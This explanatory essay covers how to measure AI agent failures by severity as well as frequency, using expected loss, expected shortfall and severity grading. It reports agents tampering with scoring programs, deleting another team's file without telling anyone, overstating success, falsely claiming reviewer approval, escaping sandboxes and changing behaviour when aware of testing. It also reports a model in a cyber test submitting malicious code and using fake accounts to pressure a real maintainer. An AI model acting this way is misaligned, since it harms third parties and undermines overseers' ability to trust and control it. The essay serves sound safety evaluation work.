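A failure rate counts every failure equally. The "calculator hacking" that OpenAI found in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers was a fairly minor fault. An agent that deleted a customer's database at the same rate would be far more dangerous. To tell these apart, testers have to measure how much harm failures do as well as how often they happen.

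### Two agents with the same expected loss

The simplest way to combine frequency and severity is the expected loss. This is the average loss over all runs, including those that lose nothing:

expected loss = Σ (probability of an outcome) × (loss from that outcome)

Suppose agent A loses 10 dollars in one run in ten, while agent B loses a million dollars in one run in a million. Their expected losses are the same:

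agent A: 0.1 × 10 = 1 dollar per run

agent B: 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 dollar per run

In a test of 10,000 runs, agent A fails about 1,000 times, and testers can estimate its expected loss per run with a standard error of 3 cents. Agent B has only a 1% chance of failing even once in a test of that size. Its estimated loss is therefore zero in 99% of tests and at least 100 dollars per run in the rest. Estimating B's expected loss as precisely as A's would take about 1.1 billion runs.

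A test with no failures is also weak evidence that agent B is safe. If it completes 10,000 runs without failing, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on its failure rate at three in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At a million dollars per failure, the expected loss could still be as high as 300 dollars per run.

A business that ran agent A 1,000 times a day would lose about 1,000 dollars every day. With agent B, it would lose a million dollars at once, but only every 2.7 years on average. An insurer that covered thousands of such businesses might charge the same premium for either agent, because B's failures would come often enough to average out. But a single business with less than a million dollars in reserve could go bankrupt the first time B failed.

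### The worst share of cases

Expected shortfall, a measure from finance, is the mean loss in the worst given share of cases. If V(u) is the loss that a share u of runs reaches or exceeds, the expected shortfall for the worst share a is

expected shortfall = (1/a) × ∫ from 0 to a of V(u) du

To measure the worst 1% of 10,000 recorded runs, testers average the 100 largest losses. The table gives the true values for the two agents.

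| Share of runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | $1 | $1 |
| Worst 10% | $10 | $10 |
| Worst 1% | $10 | $100 |
| Worst 0.01% | $10 | $10,000 |
| Worst 0.0001% | $10 | $1,000,000 |

The agents have the same expected shortfall until the share drops below 10%, because any larger share includes all the failures of both. Expected shortfall therefore helps only if testers choose a share small enough for the failure that worries them and have data from that part of the tail. If agent B completes all 10,000 test runs without failing, its measured shortfall is zero at every share.

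*SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms from language models, reports expected shortfall (also called conditional value at risk) for the worst 5% of cases. On a score that accumulates risk across several kinds of harm, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a shortfall of 1.69, DeepSeek-Chat 5.73 and Mistral-Large 5.99. Models with similar averages differed clearly in the tail. The scale is logarithmic, so a score three times as high does not mean three times the harm. The worst 5% is also a broad tail, in which agents A and B would differ only between 10 and 20 dollars.

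A worst-k average applies a similar idea to groups of prompts by averaging only a model's k worst tasks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on 30 tasks in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*. Ten of the tasks covered safety topics such as self-harm and cybercrime, with 34 to 237 prompts each. The researchers measured how often attacks drew unsafe answers. Models trained to reason did 2.9 points worse than their base models on average across all ten safety tasks. The gap was 6.5 points for the worst five tasks, 8.2 for the worst three and 11.3 for the single worst.

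The k worst tasks are those with the highest failure rates, but failures on other tasks may do more harm. OpenAI's o1 gave unsafe answers to 97% of the copyright prompts but only 19% of those about violence, so copyright would weigh heavily in its worst-k average. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by asking experts to choose three high-risk or representative tasks in each area before seeing any results. On the three safety tasks the experts chose, the gap was 6.1 points.

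Testers can also take the worst result for each item. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a tool for the European Union's code of practice on AI. The tool scores each item under several conditions, and it can keep only the lowest score for each item and average these across items. A disastrous score on one item among 100 can therefore lower the average by at most one point on a 100-point scale.

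### Averaging severity grades

Few failures come with a price in dollars, so graders usually sort them into levels such as low, medium and high. Rabanser and colleagues gave these three levels weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If an agent broke several rules in one task, only the most serious violation counted. They then calculated

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those violations)

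Suppose one agent commits eight low-severity violations in 100 tasks and another commits two high-severity ones. Both score 0.98. Under these weights, one high-severity violation counts as much as four low-severity ones, which is hard to defend if the high-severity one exposes a customer's private data and the low-severity ones are clerical errors.

The average weight is even more misleading by itself. An agent whose only violation is serious has an average weight of 1. If it also commits nine minor violations, the average falls to 0.325, so breaking more rules makes the agent look less harmful. The combined score avoids this error because it also includes the share of tasks with violations. Over 100 tasks, the nine minor violations lower the combined score from 0.99 to about 0.97.

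In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. On the airline tasks, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. The group warns that even a few severe failures could make an agent unsuitable for high-stakes work.

Numbered grades can also make the differences between levels look too small. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents and used a language model to grade them. The model rated 1,468 as negligible, 1,373 as minor, 618 as significant and 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and left 27 unrated. With the levels numbered from 1 to 4, the average is 1.8, slightly below "minor". But if failures at the four levels cost $0, $100, $10,000 and $1 million each, the severe cases, about 3% of the reports, would account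 for 95% of the total loss. The site has not verified the reports, and they can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many runs went well.

Some scores combine severity with other factors. *CART* (2026), a system for finding faults in language models, rates each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, for how widely the damage could spread and for how easily testers can reproduce it. It adds the grader's confidence, rescaled to a maximum of 5, and takes a weighted average. With equal weights, a failure that scores 5, 5, 1 and 1 gets the same 3.0 as one that scores 2, 2, 4 and 4. The first might be a catastrophe that testers saw only once, and its rarity lowers its priority for review. Users of *CART* can give severity more weight, but any weighted average lets a low score on one factor offset a high score on another.

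### Recent rates of serious misconduct

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The published rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. It was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

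According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Five runs of 25 scenarios would make 125 runs, so one case of cheating would add 0.8 percentage points to a model's rate. The actual design must be a little more complicated, since some published rates are not multiples of 0.8%, but the uncertainty is clearly large. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test can distinguish a model that cheats in 4% of runs from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8%, but not reliably from a model that cheats in 2%.

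The rate also gives every case of cheating the same weight. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan lists the test under "loss of control", one of its four areas of catastrophic risk. That label describes what such behaviour might lead to in a more powerful system, and most cheating in the test may have been no worse than deleting that file.

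Gray Swan reports other dangers separately. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons and 2.9% of attempts to get help with biological weapons. Averaging these with the model's cheating rate would give 1.7%, which has no useful meaning.

Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos 5.2 model in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine an agent. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the model was less prone to escape in controlled tests.

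That result doesn't show how often the model would escape in real use or how much damage an escape could do. The damage would depend on what the model could reach outside the sandbox.

The model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a separate set of audits in which Anthropic looked for this suspicion in the model's internal activity. An automated judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If it made the model more careful, the sandbox tests would underestimate the risk in real use.

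In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. Severe overstatement of success and severe evasion of oversight each occurred in about 2% of sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. "Severe" here describes the agent's conduct rather than the resulting damage. An honest mistake that destroys a database can do more harm than a false claim that sound code was approved.

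### What one incident can show

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Among other things, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

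Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. That is enough to show the behaviour was not a fluke, but the rate would be the same if all nine runs had been harmless visits to a public website. Only the record of what the model did shows how serious the incident was. Anthropic examined one transcript in depth and the other eight separately, and the institute published an independent report alongside Anthropic's.

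A record like this can also lead testers to ask questions that a rate would not prompt, such as whether the model mistook a real person for part of the simulation. One transcript may not be enough to answer that, but testers could replay the scenario many times, tell the model in half of the runs that the target is real, and compare how often it attacks with and without that information.

Anthropic had already investigated four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the rate of such rare events depends on which transcripts investigators count. Anthropic found three of the incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of tests that might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many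 kinds and found only those three and a fourth it had discovered after the first search, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower mainly because the wider search included so many transcripts from other kinds of work.

The details of the four tests are more useful for preventing another incident than either rate, which wouldn't help much. All four came from the same outside partner, and in each, Claude was told that it had no internet access when a configuration error had connected it.

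### Where averages work well

Averages are still the better measure for harms that are small, frequent and additive. Ten overcharges of 10 dollars do about as much harm as one of 100 dollars, so the total is what matters. Over a million runs, agent A loses about a million dollars even though no single failure looks serious, and a company that watched only for disasters would miss the loss.

An average also uses every run, so a precise estimate takes fewer runs. With 10,000 runs before an update and 10,000 after it, testers could usually detect a drop in agent A's failure rate from 10% to 9%. The expected shortfall for the worst 1% would depend on only 100 runs from each set. Comparing single worst cases is harder still, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of runs. A company that ran an agent 100,000 times would probably find a worse failure than one that ran the same agent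 1,000 times.

Averages are less useful when losses are irreversible or happen together. Copies of a model share weights, so one unusual kind of prompt could make thousands of them fail on the same day. An insurer could not then rely on good luck at some businesses to offset losses at others.

### Hard limits on some failures

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as breaching a hard constraint, so better performance elsewhere cannot make up for an unacceptable risk. A developer could first reject any agent likely to cause a million-dollar loss more than once in ten million runs, then rank the remaining agents by expected loss. Agent A would pass the first step and agent B would fail it, even though their averages are equal.

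*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly argues that when losses have a long tail, researchers should put limits on the probability and size of the worst outcomes, because the mean does not describe what matters.

Safety engineers already work with such limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They also cite SIL 4, the strictest level in a standard for industrial control systems, which they say requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000.

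By the 3/n rule, confirming the aviation target by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Engineers therefore also need evidence from the design. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes how nuclear regulators require several layers of protection and continual checks on the assumptions behind them. If their failures are independent, two safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 times would fail together once in 100 million times. A second copy of the same model might be a poor safeguard because it could make the same mistake as the first.

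A hard limit is useful only if someone can check it, and testing can never establish a rate of zero. Deliberately searching for faults is more efficient than random testing but can still miss some. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks this way does not mean the risks are low. A limit can also reward the wrong behaviour, since an agent that refuses every task will never breach it.

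Developers can apply both standards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment (AI behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions) is low. It argues separately that safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm. The second claim needs its own evidence because the first could be true if catastrophes are unlikely, even if nothing would stop one once it began.
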